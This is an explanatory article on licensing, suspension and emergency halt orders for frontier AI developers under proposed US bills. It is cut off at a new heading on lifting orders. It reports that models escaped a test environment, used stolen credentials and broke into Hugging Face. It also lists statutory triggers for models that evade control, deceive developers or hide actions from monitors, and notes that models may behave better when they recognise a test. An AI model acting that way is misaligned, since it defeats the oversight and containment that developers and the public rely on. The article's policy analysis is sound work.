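# Suspending, revoking and enforcing licenses for frontier AI developers

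## What a frontier AI license is and what withdrawing it means

A frontier AI license is a government permission that a company would need before it could lawfully train, release or run one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because capability is hard to measure, lawmakers usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, and US proposals commonly set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires such a license. Researchers, senators and advocacy groups have proposed one since 2023, and two bills now in the House of Representatives would let officials halt a model that lacks one.

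A software company may ordinarily sell whatever it builds until a law or court stops it. Where a license is required, the activity is illegal for everyone except license holders, who may do it on stated conditions. Drivers, banks, airlines and nuclear plants are all licensed this way. A driver who loses his license and keeps driving commits an offense however carefully he drives, and the prosecutor has to prove only that he drove. Licensing frontier models would work in much the same way. The government would have to justify withdrawing a developer's license, but after that any further use of the model would itself be illegal.

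### What the proposals would license

A license can cover the training of a model, its deployment (offering it to people outside the company) or the developer as a firm. What it covers determines how much stops when the government withdraws it. For example, a company called Marlow might sell access to a model, Marlow 4, while training a successor. If the license covers only deployment, withdrawing it takes Marlow 4 off the market, but the training run continues and Marlow's engineers can keep using Marlow 4. If it covers only training, the run stops and Marlow 4 stays on sale. If it covers the whole firm, Marlow has to stop the training run and stop selling Marlow 4 and every older model it still offers.

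*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by two dozen researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, discusses two ways to make developers follow safety standards. A government could empower a supervisory authority to find and punish breaches, or it could require licenses to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. The paper warns that a badly balanced licensing regime could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

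In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework under which the company would hold the license. Firms building sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body, and their licenses would depend on managing risks, testing models before release and reporting incidents.

The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), from Senator Mitt Romney and three other senators, would require developers to notify an oversight body before a training run and obtain a license before release. The license would come in tiers based on risk. A low-risk model could be released as open source, with its weights (the numbers learned in training, which let anyone with enough chips run a copy) free to download, while a riskier one could be released only to vetted customers or for limited public use. The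 evaluation would cover only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. The policy archive AGORA, which reproduces the framework, mistakenly lists it as enacted, but it is a set of options put to Congress.

Also in 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted a complete model bill that would create a federal agency to issue permits for training and deploying the riskiest AI systems.

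ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposes the broadest scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It has three licenses. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need another, tied to a declared purpose and sector. The third would apply to cloud companies and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A facility running at that speed would take over three years to perform 10^25 operations, so this license would cover operators far too small to train a covered model in any practical time. The compute license is meant to track where large-scale computing goes, and it would require operators to know who their customers are.

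These proposals cover how a company gets permission in much more detail than how it loses it. The Romney framework contains no procedure for suspending or revoking a license. ControlAI's document gives a board of experts the power to order the shutdown of dangerous models, but does not connect that power to the three licenses or set out steps for using it. The vocabulary for withdrawing a license therefore has to come mostly from fields with older licensing systems.

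### Suspension, revocation and the measures around them

Suppose Marlow 4 has a one-year deployment license that requires Marlow to keep the weights secure and block requests for help with biological weapons. A regulator dissatisfied with Marlow would have several tools, which differ in how they affect the license and what Marlow must do to return to normal.

The mildest penalty is a fine. For example, Marlow reports a security lapse two weeks late and the regulator fines it, but its license and model are unaffected.

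An amendment changes a license's conditions. If testers found that Marlow 4 was better at breaking into computer networks than anyone had thought, the regulator could rewrite the license so that only vetted customers may use those abilities. Marlow would keep a narrower license. The tiers in the Romney group's framework would suit this, since a regulator could move a model down from public use to vetted customers without shutting it down.

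A suspension withdraws the permission until a set date or until the holder meets a condition. Suppose users discover a reliable way around the block on biological weapons, and the regulator suspends the license until Marlow repairs the block. Offering Marlow 4 in the meantime is unlawful, but Marlow keeps its license and can resume after the repair without applying again.

A revocation withdraws the permission with no end date. It fits a case where the regulator learns that Marlow faked its safety tests, because the regulator then doubts the company itself, and there is no single defect to repair. Marlow may return only as a new applicant and must persuade the regulator that it deserves a license. A suspended company has the easier task of meeting a condition already set in writing.

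A regulator can also refuse to renew a license. When Marlow 4's one-year license runs out, refusal has the same effect as revocation, but the regulator only has to show that the new application falls short, not that Marlow broke a rule. Short license terms therefore give a regulator a good deal of leverage. US law limits this leverage a little, because under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, a licensee who applies for renewal on time keeps the old license until the agency decides.

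A recall applies to products that people already have, and it may leave the maker's permission in place. A carmaker that recalls a model with bad brakes can still build cars. Whether a recall works for AI depends on where the copies of the model are. If customers use Marlow 4 over the internet, Marlow can replace it with a repaired version on its own servers within hours. If Marlow has published the weights, the copies are on machines it does not control, and it can only ask people to delete or replace them. Revocation has the same problem, so it would achieve least in the lowest-risk tier of the Romney framework, the one that permits open release.

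### A power to halt a model without a license

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would license auditors rather than AI developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private auditor that reports on their safety practices at least every six months. The auditor would need a license from the Commerce Department, which would have to revoke it on certain findings, including that the auditor had lost its independence from the AI industry. Revocation would not stop the developer's models, but the developer would have to hire another licensed auditor or face civil penalties.

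The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register, which resembles licensing but is weaker. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file, renewed every year, that gives names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The bill contains no safety test for registration and no power to turn a developer away, so a company that files truthfully and pays the fee could proceed without any official judging whether its model is safe before release. The penalty for operating without registration would be $10,000 a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance.

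That judgment comes later, in a separate section of the bill, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. The power covers every developer of a frontier model, including those too small to need an auditor or to register. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them, so it is a suspension in the sense used above. In practice it could come close to a revocation, because the bill sets no limit on renewals. A model could stay suspended for years if the Secretary made a new written finding before each 90-day period ended.

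A license differs from a power like this mainly in who loses when the government does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses unless the Secretary acts to continue it, and if the developer asks for a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it. Under a license, the applicant has to show that the model is safe enough and may not begin while waiting for an answer. An underfunded or timid agency would therefore let models through under a halt power and hold them back under licensing. To reduce the delays under licensing, ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications that closely resemble ones already licensed. Anyone who thinks the government will usually learn of a danger too late has reason to prefer the license, while someone who expects officials to be slow or captured by politics will probably prefer the halt power, because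 the developer can continue while officials delay.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a second House bill, by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, does not involve a license. It would require operators of the most expensive AI systems to maintain the technical means to stop them, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order an operator to use those means after a serious incident. The order could range from cutting off certain accounts to a complete shutdown. The operator would have to preserve the weights, so the model could in principle return. The bill gives the order no end date and does not say when the department must lift it, though the operator can petition for reconsideration and go to court. Such an order fits neither definition well, because there is no license to restore and no application to file, and a shutdown would last until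 the department or a judge ended it.

In June 2026 a US government directive that did not rely on either bill led to the withdrawal of two deployed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither House bill has become law. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's page on the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was introduced the same day and is before the Homeland Security Committee, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new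 Congress.

A third proposal is closer to a license than the other two. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) describes companion bills by Senator Bernie Sanders (S. 5493) and Representative Greg Casar (H.R. 10538) that would pause work on systems above 10^25 operations until a federal safety and review process is running. Both bills are in committee. If the review process approved models one at a time, the pause would in effect become a licensing scheme.

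The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Any bill that both chambers have not passed by then lapses, and a sponsor has to reintroduce it with a new number and a new committee referral. All of these bills will lapse unless Congress passes them within the month.

The FRONTIER Act is likely to return in a different form. Trahan published an outline of a rewrite on November 19, but a week later Broadband Breakfast found no bill text for it. The introduced version would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, while the outline would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

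Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post in the House Democratic leadership. This makes a vote more likely, but does less to improve the chances of a bill becoming law. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 Democrats to 44 Republicans, short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. A bill would also need a Republican president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

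## Grounds for suspending or revoking a license

A regulator can withdraw a license only by showing that a ground listed in law applies. Five grounds matter for frontier AI: a dangerous capability that testers find after approval, an incident, a false or misleading submission, a breach of license conditions, and new knowledge that makes an old approval look wrong. Some of these concern only the model, not the developer's conduct, so a company can lose its license without having done anything wrong.

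### The five grounds

A regulator may act against a license when a dangerous capability is found after approval. Suppose Marlow 4 passes its safety tests in January and gets its one-year license. In June, university researchers connect it to laboratory software, which the January testers had not tried, and find that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The regulator has to prove only that the model has this ability, that Marlow's safeguards do not reliably keep users away from it, and that the harm could be serious. This ground applies even if Marlow was honest and careful throughout. The best evidence is a test that Marlow's own engineers can repeat. A suspension or a narrower license is usually appropriate, since Marlow may be able to fix the problem.

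An incident is an event that has already happened, such as a model breaking into a company's network or thieves copying the model's weights. The regulator has to prove that the event happened and what part the model played. Server logs often make this easier than proving that a model has a particular capability, but it gets harder when the model was only one of several tools an attacker used. A regulator can reasonably suspend a license after a serious incident before anyone knows who was at fault. Fault then affects how long the suspension lasts. If the thieves used a previously unknown flaw, the developer can resume once it has repaired the flaw. If the developer had left a server open for months, it has probably also breached its license conditions.

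A regulator can suspend or revoke a license over a false or misleading submission even if the model is safe. It has to prove that Marlow stated something untrue or left something out, and that the error was material, meaning it could have affected the decision. Laws differ on whether the regulator must also prove that the company knew about the error. Requiring knowledge protects companies that make honest mistakes, but investigators then have to establish who inside the company knew what and when.

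A breach of license conditions is usually the easiest ground to prove. If a developer's license requires it to encrypt its model weights and an inspector finds an unencrypted copy, the regulator can prove a breach without showing that anyone was in danger or, under most licensing laws, that the developer meant to break the rule. This is easy only if the conditions are specific. If the license just required the developer to "maintain adequate safeguards", the two sides would have to argue about risk.

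New knowledge can undermine the evidence that a model is safe without revealing a new dangerous capability. Suppose a regulator approved a model because it refused every dangerous request in a standard test, and researchers later show that models can recognize that test and behave better while taking it. The regulator has lost its reason for believing the model safe, although nobody has caught it doing anything dangerous. That may be enough to suspend or revoke a license, whereas an official with only the power to order a halt would have to show that the model is dangerous.

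Fault also affects whether a developer gets time to repair its model before facing revocation. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to withdraw a license must first give the holder written notice and an opportunity to comply, unless the holder acted willfully or public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A developer that lied can therefore face revocation proceedings at once.

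The Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear plants in the United States, lists most of these grounds in one provision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may revoke a license for a material false statement in the application, for a breach of the license terms, or because of conditions, however discovered, that would have justified refusing the license originally. The last ground requires no fault, and it would cover both the virus and the discredited test.

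Revoking a license when a developer no longer meets the criteria for granting one is only as predictable as those criteria. The Center for AI Policy's model bill would have an agency score applications partly on the applicant's resources, abilities and reputation. In *RTFB*, a 2024 section-by-section commentary on the bill, the blogger thezvi objects that officials could refuse a company they disliked. If the same criteria governed revocation, a company could lose its license because officials had come to think less of it.

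The model bill's permits would also make some revocations unnecessary, because each permit is narrow. The four kinds cover hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment. As thezvi describes it, a deployment permit covers one final version of a model, offered to a specific set of users, and a developer that substantially changes either one has to apply again. If Marlow added a major new feature to Marlow 4 without applying again, the agency would only have to show that no permit covered the changed version. A training permit would also cover only the features that the developer declared in advance.

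The same bill has a capability trigger that doesn't require an official to judge how dangerous a system is or the developer to have done anything wrong. Developers of "medium-concern" systems, initially those trained with at least 10^24 operations, would have to test them every month on a set of standardized tests, or benchmarks. If a system scored 80 percent on any of them, the developer would have to report it and stop training, because the system would now count as "high-concern" and need permits. But benchmark scores are only a rough measure of danger, so the trigger could catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

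### Triggers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce one ground for halting a model, an "imminent catastrophic risk". In the U.S. House of Representatives text, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

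- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The definition sets no minimum probability or time limit, so the Secretary would have wide discretion to decide what is impending. The single-incident rule is stricter. A model that committed a thousand unrelated frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in losses without meeting the threshold, unless the Secretary could treat them as one incident. Falls in share prices do not count, because the bill excludes lost equity value from "property".

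The Secretary's power to issue an order depends on whether a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, not on whether its developer has complied with the bill. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, plus a technical assessment if the Secretary has published relevant test methods.

The bill separately defines four "critical safety incidents":

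- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior.

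None of these alone would allow the government to halt a model. The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and Commerce could order an extra assessment of the largest developers. The Secretary could halt the model only after finding that the incident revealed an imminent catastrophic risk. The theft of Marlow 4's weights would clearly be a critical safety incident, but a suspension could not stop the thieves from using their copy, just as it could not stop people from using published weights.

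Under the bill, a failed audit would not by itself let officials stop a model. Auditors would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If new information or an unexpected capability overturned an earlier favorable finding, the auditor would have seven days to file a supplemental report. This is the bill's version of the new-capability and new-knowledge grounds. The developer would then describe what it had done or intended to do in response. The bill does not itself require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations, but it directs Commerce to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The model could stay in use throughout unless the auditor also saw an imminent catastrophic risk, which it would have to refer to the Secretary within 72 hours.

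The bill also treats dishonesty much more mildly than nuclear law does. A very large developer that makes a material misrepresentation or omission in its post-assessment report, which it files in reply to an audit, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day but not suspension. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, which might force the company to correct the report, but the model could keep running. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company could lose its license for a comparable falsehood in its license application. The FRONTIER Act has no developer license to revoke, so dishonesty would have to be a separate ground for an order, and the bill does not make it one.

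### Grounds for revoking an auditor's license

For auditors, the FRONTIER Act is far stricter. Commerce would have to write rules under which the following findings *require* it to revoke the license of an independent verification organization (IVO):

- The plan it submitted to get the license is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from that plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
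- A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation.
- Advances in technology have made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill's auditing section.

Commerce could add to the list. An auditor could lose its license on several of these findings without doing anything wrong, for example if an AI company bought its parent company or if models became able to defeat its tests. The second example, obsolescence, is the clearest case of revoking a license because of new knowledge, and the bill has no equivalent ground for stopping a developer's model.

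An auditor can keep its license despite a finding about failed models if it identified the problem, recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the failure came from the developer's refusal to make them. An auditor that worked carefully but missed the problem has no defense. This encourages auditors to look hard for problems, but also to protect themselves by flagging every conceivable weakness and recommending a correction for each. Commerce officials would then have to work out which warnings mattered.

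Mandatory revocation also has a drawback. If only three or four licensed auditors existed, a finding against one would leave its clients looking for a replacement. Knowing this, officials who would have been willing to suspend the auditor temporarily might avoid making the finding at all.

### Triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act depends on an event. The Department of Homeland Security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, and the U.S. House of Representatives text limits that term to things that happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. There are four kinds of covered incident:

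- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include changing its own safety restrictions without authorization and gaining access to its own weights.

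Only the kind of incident involving deaths or damage has a minimum level of harm. A model that hid one trivial action from a monitoring program would technically qualify, although the department's order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Some kinds of incident would be hard to prove. Logs can show that a system concealed an action, but researchers have no settled way to establish that it concealed an intention.

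Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), described the bill's emergency power as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The power in the bill is narrower and would not cover a dangerous system that has not yet caused a covered incident. The bill mentions "credible risk" only as something for the department to consider when it writes rules on the shutdown tools companies must maintain.

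| Ground | Halt under the FRONTIER Act? | Halt under the AI Kill Switch Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability found later | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | No, until an incident occurs |
| Incident | Only if it reveals an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if it is on the list and outside testing |
| False submission | No, a fine | No, a fine at most |
| Breach of the bill's duties | No, a fine or court order | No emergency order, but a fine or lawsuit |
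| New knowledge undermining approval | Only if it reveals an imminent catastrophic risk | No |

### Hard cases

Marlow 4 could pass every test in 2027 and fail badly under a better method in 2028, even though Marlow had done nothing wrong. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order if the failure showed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would have to describe a corrective action if one could remove the risk. If the new method came from a university and Marlow 4 still passed Commerce's published methods, the government's own record would contain a result in Marlow's favor, because the technical assessment has to use the published methods. A sensible Secretary would issue a provisional order, which does not need the assessment, and update the published methods before the order expired. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have to wait until someone was hurt or the model escaped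 its controls.

The main objection to halting a blameless developer's model is that it discourages testing. If a new test by Marlow's own engineers can force the company's best product off the market, managers have a reason not to run it. Independent auditors reduce this problem because they test whether or not Marlow wants them to. Lifting the halt as soon as Marlow repairs the model also helps. Requiring fault before halting a model would be worse, because if the company had been honest, the government would have to leave on sale a model it knew could help people make a virus.

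California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed a compromise. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a state report recommends a power to halt models that pose an imminent catastrophic threat, but the state would intervene directly only in exceptional cases, when the company cannot or will not act. Marlow would not face an order if it pulled the model itself. But officials would have to prove both the danger and that Marlow could not or would not act, and they might have only hours to do it.

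Suppose that Marlow fakes a safety report and the model turns out to be harmless. Neither House bill would stop the model. Revoking the license would take a safe product away from customers, which seems excessive, while a large fine would punish Marlow without hurting them. But the regulator usually knows that the model is harmless only because somebody later ran the tests that Marlow pretended to run. If the penalty for faking is small whenever the model happens to be safe, every developer that expects to pass has a reason to skip the tests, and some of them will be wrong about their models. The false report is therefore serious because of the risk from later models. A license law could suspend the license until an independent tester had redone the work, which would cut off customers for weeks, and reserve revocation for companies that faked a report again.

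When a customer misuses a model, a regulator must decide whether the customer or the developer should lose permission. Suppose a criminal group uses Marlow 4 to write software that shuts down hospital computers. The FRONTIER Act could cover this even though people directed the attack, because help with a cyber weapon counts if that help is not publicly available and the potential harm is large enough. An order can apply to particular persons or uses, so the Secretary could require Marlow to cut off the group and others like it while everyone else kept access. That seems right unless Marlow had ignored warnings about the group, in which case a licensing regulator could also act against Marlow for breaching its license conditions.

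The AI Kill Switch Act is less clear on misuse. Its deaths-or-damage trigger covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator", and the bill does not define "operator". If a customer who runs the model counts as an operator, Marlow could argue that the criminals intended the attack, so the department has no power to act. The department would answer that it is enough that Marlow, the developer, did not intend it.

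In the last case, Marlow 4 can give dangerous help with a weapon, but so can a rival's model whose weights anyone can download. Marlow would argue that its help is therefore "publicly available" and falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The Secretary would reply that the bill's exclusion for public information applies only if people can get substantially similar information from a source *other than a foundation model* (a general-purpose AI model). This wording suggests that the drafters did not want one developer to use another's model as an excuse. The bill does not settle the conflict between the two phrases.

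Both readings have a drawback. Under Marlow's, once one developer released a dangerous open model, the government could not act against any other developer whose model gave the same help. Under the Secretary's, the government could shut down Marlow 4 while the criminals switched to the rival's model, leaving the public hardly any safer. Suspending Marlow makes most sense if its model is easier to use or noticeably more capable than the free one, and officials should have to show that.

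### Testing the bills on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Turkish news agency Anadolu identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one still in internal testing. The models escaped the restrictions of a test environment, used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown software vulnerability while pursuing a narrow test objective. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* reports that Hugging Face found unauthorized access to limited internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

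Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which became the main argument for the bill. But the published text has a drafting stamp of July 13, about a week before the disclosure, and is poorly suited to the breach. Fox News concluded that the breach would probably not trigger the bill because it happened during a structured test.

The department could argue that the red-teaming ended once the models were inside another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* describes the models as having broken out of one. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could reply that the models were still working on the test it had set them. I expect OpenAI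 would have the stronger argument on the current wording.

Another obstacle is that the bill covers a company only if it offers the system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Broadband Breakfast points out that OpenAI had not released the model in the breach, and a model still in testing has no customers or revenue. Read literally, the revenue test would also exclude any model in its first calendar year on sale, when its dangers are least understood. The department could fix this, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. But it cannot change the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

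Even without those obstacles, the breach does not clearly match any incident on the list. The reported damage was far below $100 million. The loss-of-control trigger requires a system to pursue an unintended goal, but these models used unauthorized means to pursue the goal OpenAI had given them. The department could argue that breaking into Hugging Face became a goal in its own right, or that escaping the test environment amounted to changing safety restrictions without permission.

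The FRONTIER Act fits better, since it covers development and internal use and has no general exception for testing. The bill does not define "loss of control", but escaping the test environment looks like one, so OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours. It is much less certain that the Secretary could have halted the models. Their conduct qualifies, because they carried out a cyberattack without human direction. But the Secretary would also have had to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, when the known result was access to some datasets and credentials. The best argument would be that many companies download software from Hugging Face, so an attacker inside it could have spread malicious code widely. The risk must also be present or impending, so that argument would have been strongest while the models were still active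 and weak once OpenAI had contained them.

If OpenAI had held a license that required it to keep models under test isolated from the internet and from other companies' systems, the regulator would have had to prove only that the models got out, rather than estimate how many people might have died. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for containment language after the breach (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan's planned rewrite would expand incident reporting, according to the Politico account that Lau and colleagues cite. Unless the drafters also make a containment failure a ground for an emergency order, a developer that broke the new rule would pay a fine and could keep running the model.

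## Emergency halt orders issued without a prior hearing

Even a clear ground for action takes time to prove, and in an ordinary case the model keeps running while the regulator notifies the company, hears its answer and decides. An emergency order takes effect when officials deliver it, and the company argues its case afterwards. Both House bills and the Center for AI Policy's model bill contain a power of this kind, but they limit it in very different ways.

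### When halting first is worth the cost

In the earlier example, a university lab reports that Marlow 4 can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Marlow replies that the lab made a mistake, and a hearing would take 30 days. If the model stays on sale until then and the lab is right, someone may use it to do great harm, but if the regulator halts it and the lab is wrong, Marlow and its customers lose a harmless product for a month.

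Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm expected during the delay if it is, and C the cost of a mistaken halt. Waiting has an expected cost of p × H, and halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The regulator should halt first if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, if p is greater than C / (C + H).

If a halt costs $20 million a day, C is $600 million for 30 days. (The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum daily fine for disobeying an order is also $20 million, but that fine is not an estimate of what a halt costs.) Halting first then makes sense only when p is above 37.5 percent if H is $1 billion, or above about 0.6 percent if H is $100 billion. An official who thinks the lab is almost certainly mistaken should still halt the model if the possible harm is that large.

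The regulator can also lower the threshold by issuing a narrower order. If Marlow could block only biology questions for a month at a cost of $20 million, the threshold in the $1 billion case would fall from 37.5 percent to about 2 percent. Both House bills allow such orders.

The formula leaves out a good deal:

- **Harm that a halt can't prevent.** H should include only what the order would stop, which leaves out any harm from stolen or published copies of the weights.
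- **The value of a dangerous model.** The formula counts the cost of a halt only if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But a model that can help make a virus may also be useful to millions of programmers, who lose it either way. Counting that loss in both cases changes the test to p × H > C. The threshold then rises from 37.5 to 60 percent in the $1 billion case and stays at about 0.6 percent in the $100 billion case.
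- **Who pays.** Marlow's lost revenue is a poor measure of C. A customer who switches to a rival's model loses little, while a hospital that runs its scheduling on Marlow 4 could lose far more than it pays Marlow.
- **What a short wait can reveal.** Nobody knows p exactly, and a call to Marlow's engineers might show within an afternoon that the lab used the wrong version of the model. A few hours' notice is often better than either an immediate halt or a 30-day wait.
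- **Effects on later cases.** Developers that have suffered a mistaken halt may share fewer test results with officials.

Money is also an awkward unit for measuring deaths, since someone has to put a price on them before the two sides can be compared.

Neither House bill requires officials to estimate C before they act. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but the Secretary of Commerce need only determine that a catastrophic risk is imminent. The main protection against costly mistakes is therefore the limits on how long an order lasts.

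### The FRONTIER Act's clock

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before issuing a provisional order. The Secretary can skip these steps only by determining that the risk is too imminent to allow them, and must give the developer that determination and its basis in writing along with the order. The developer then gets a prompt chance to fix the problem after the halt.

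The bill sets no minimum notice period, so two hours might be enough. Every order under this section rests on an imminent risk, so the requirement for a separate written determination would make little sense if imminence always ruled out notice. A hurried Secretary could still claim that it does. In the virus case, the Secretary should have to explain why Marlow couldn't have had even an afternoon to block the dangerous requests.

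A provisional order binds the developer when it is formally delivered, but it must include a timeline for compliance. The developer then has 10 days to request an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and issue a decision within 30 days of receiving the request.

A provisional order lapses 45 days after service, seven days after the hearing decision, or when the Secretary replaces it with a final order, whichever comes first. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, gives only the 45-day maximum.

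The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order covering the same activity is in effect, and only after finding in writing that the risk exists. The Secretary must also have issued a decision after a hearing, or the 10 days for requesting a hearing must have passed without a request. A final order lasts 90 days.

The longest possible halt under one provisional order and one final order would run like this for Marlow 4, counting the day of service as day 0:

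| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order, which binds Marlow at once |
| 3 | Deadline for the Secretary to send the order to Congress |
| 10 | Marlow asks for a hearing on the last possible day |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision on the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order reaches its limit, and the Secretary issues a final order |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

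A 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final order would halt work for 135 days, which would cost $2.7 billion at the assumed $20 million a day. A cautious Secretary would issue the final order on day 44, in case a court later held that the provisional order had expired on day 45. One renewal could extend the halt to day 225, and three could take it past a year. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

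Marlow can shorten this by asking for a hearing on the day of service. The Secretary then has to decide by day 30 and issue any final order by day 37, so the two orders together can last no more than 127 days. But Marlow would then have to prepare its case while its engineers are still working out what went wrong. If Marlow doesn't ask for a hearing, the Secretary can issue a final order as early as day 11, and an order issued that day would lapse on day 101.

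The deadlines also put pressure on the government. Even if the Secretary rules against Marlow at the hearing, the halt ends within seven days unless a final order replaces it. If the Secretary misses the deadline for the hearing decision, he or she can't issue a final order until the decision is made, and the provisional order still expires on day 45. If Commerce has published test methods that bear on the danger, its staff must also apply them to Marlow 4 and write up the results before the final order. Forty-five days is a short time to do this if the department has never tested the model before.

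### The ban on repeat orders

The Secretary may not issue a second provisional order against the same developer for the same or substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. Without this rule, the Secretary could serve a new 45-day order whenever the last one ran out, and so keep Marlow 4 off the market for years on preliminary determinations, which the courts could review only on constitutional grounds.

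Suppose the order over the virus lapses on day 45 because Commerce has not finished its written finding. On day 60 the Secretary can't halt Marlow 4 again based on the same university report, but can if researchers have since discovered that the model can also attack power grids.

The answer is less clear if a second lab repeats the original virus test and gets the same result. Marlow would argue that the Secretary has already acted on this danger. The Secretary would argue that independent confirmation is a new fact, and a material one if the first order rested on a single disputed test. The Secretary's reading seems better, because the bill refers to "facts and circumstances" rather than to a different risk. But a court might worry that any new test would then restart the time limit.

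The department can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. If it runs out of time, it can lose its power to halt the model even though the danger is real and nobody has fixed it. The drafters could have let a judge extend a provisional order by two weeks for good cause, but the bill has no such extension. The Secretary's safest course would therefore be to begin work on the final order the day the provisional order goes out.

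### The duty to lift an order

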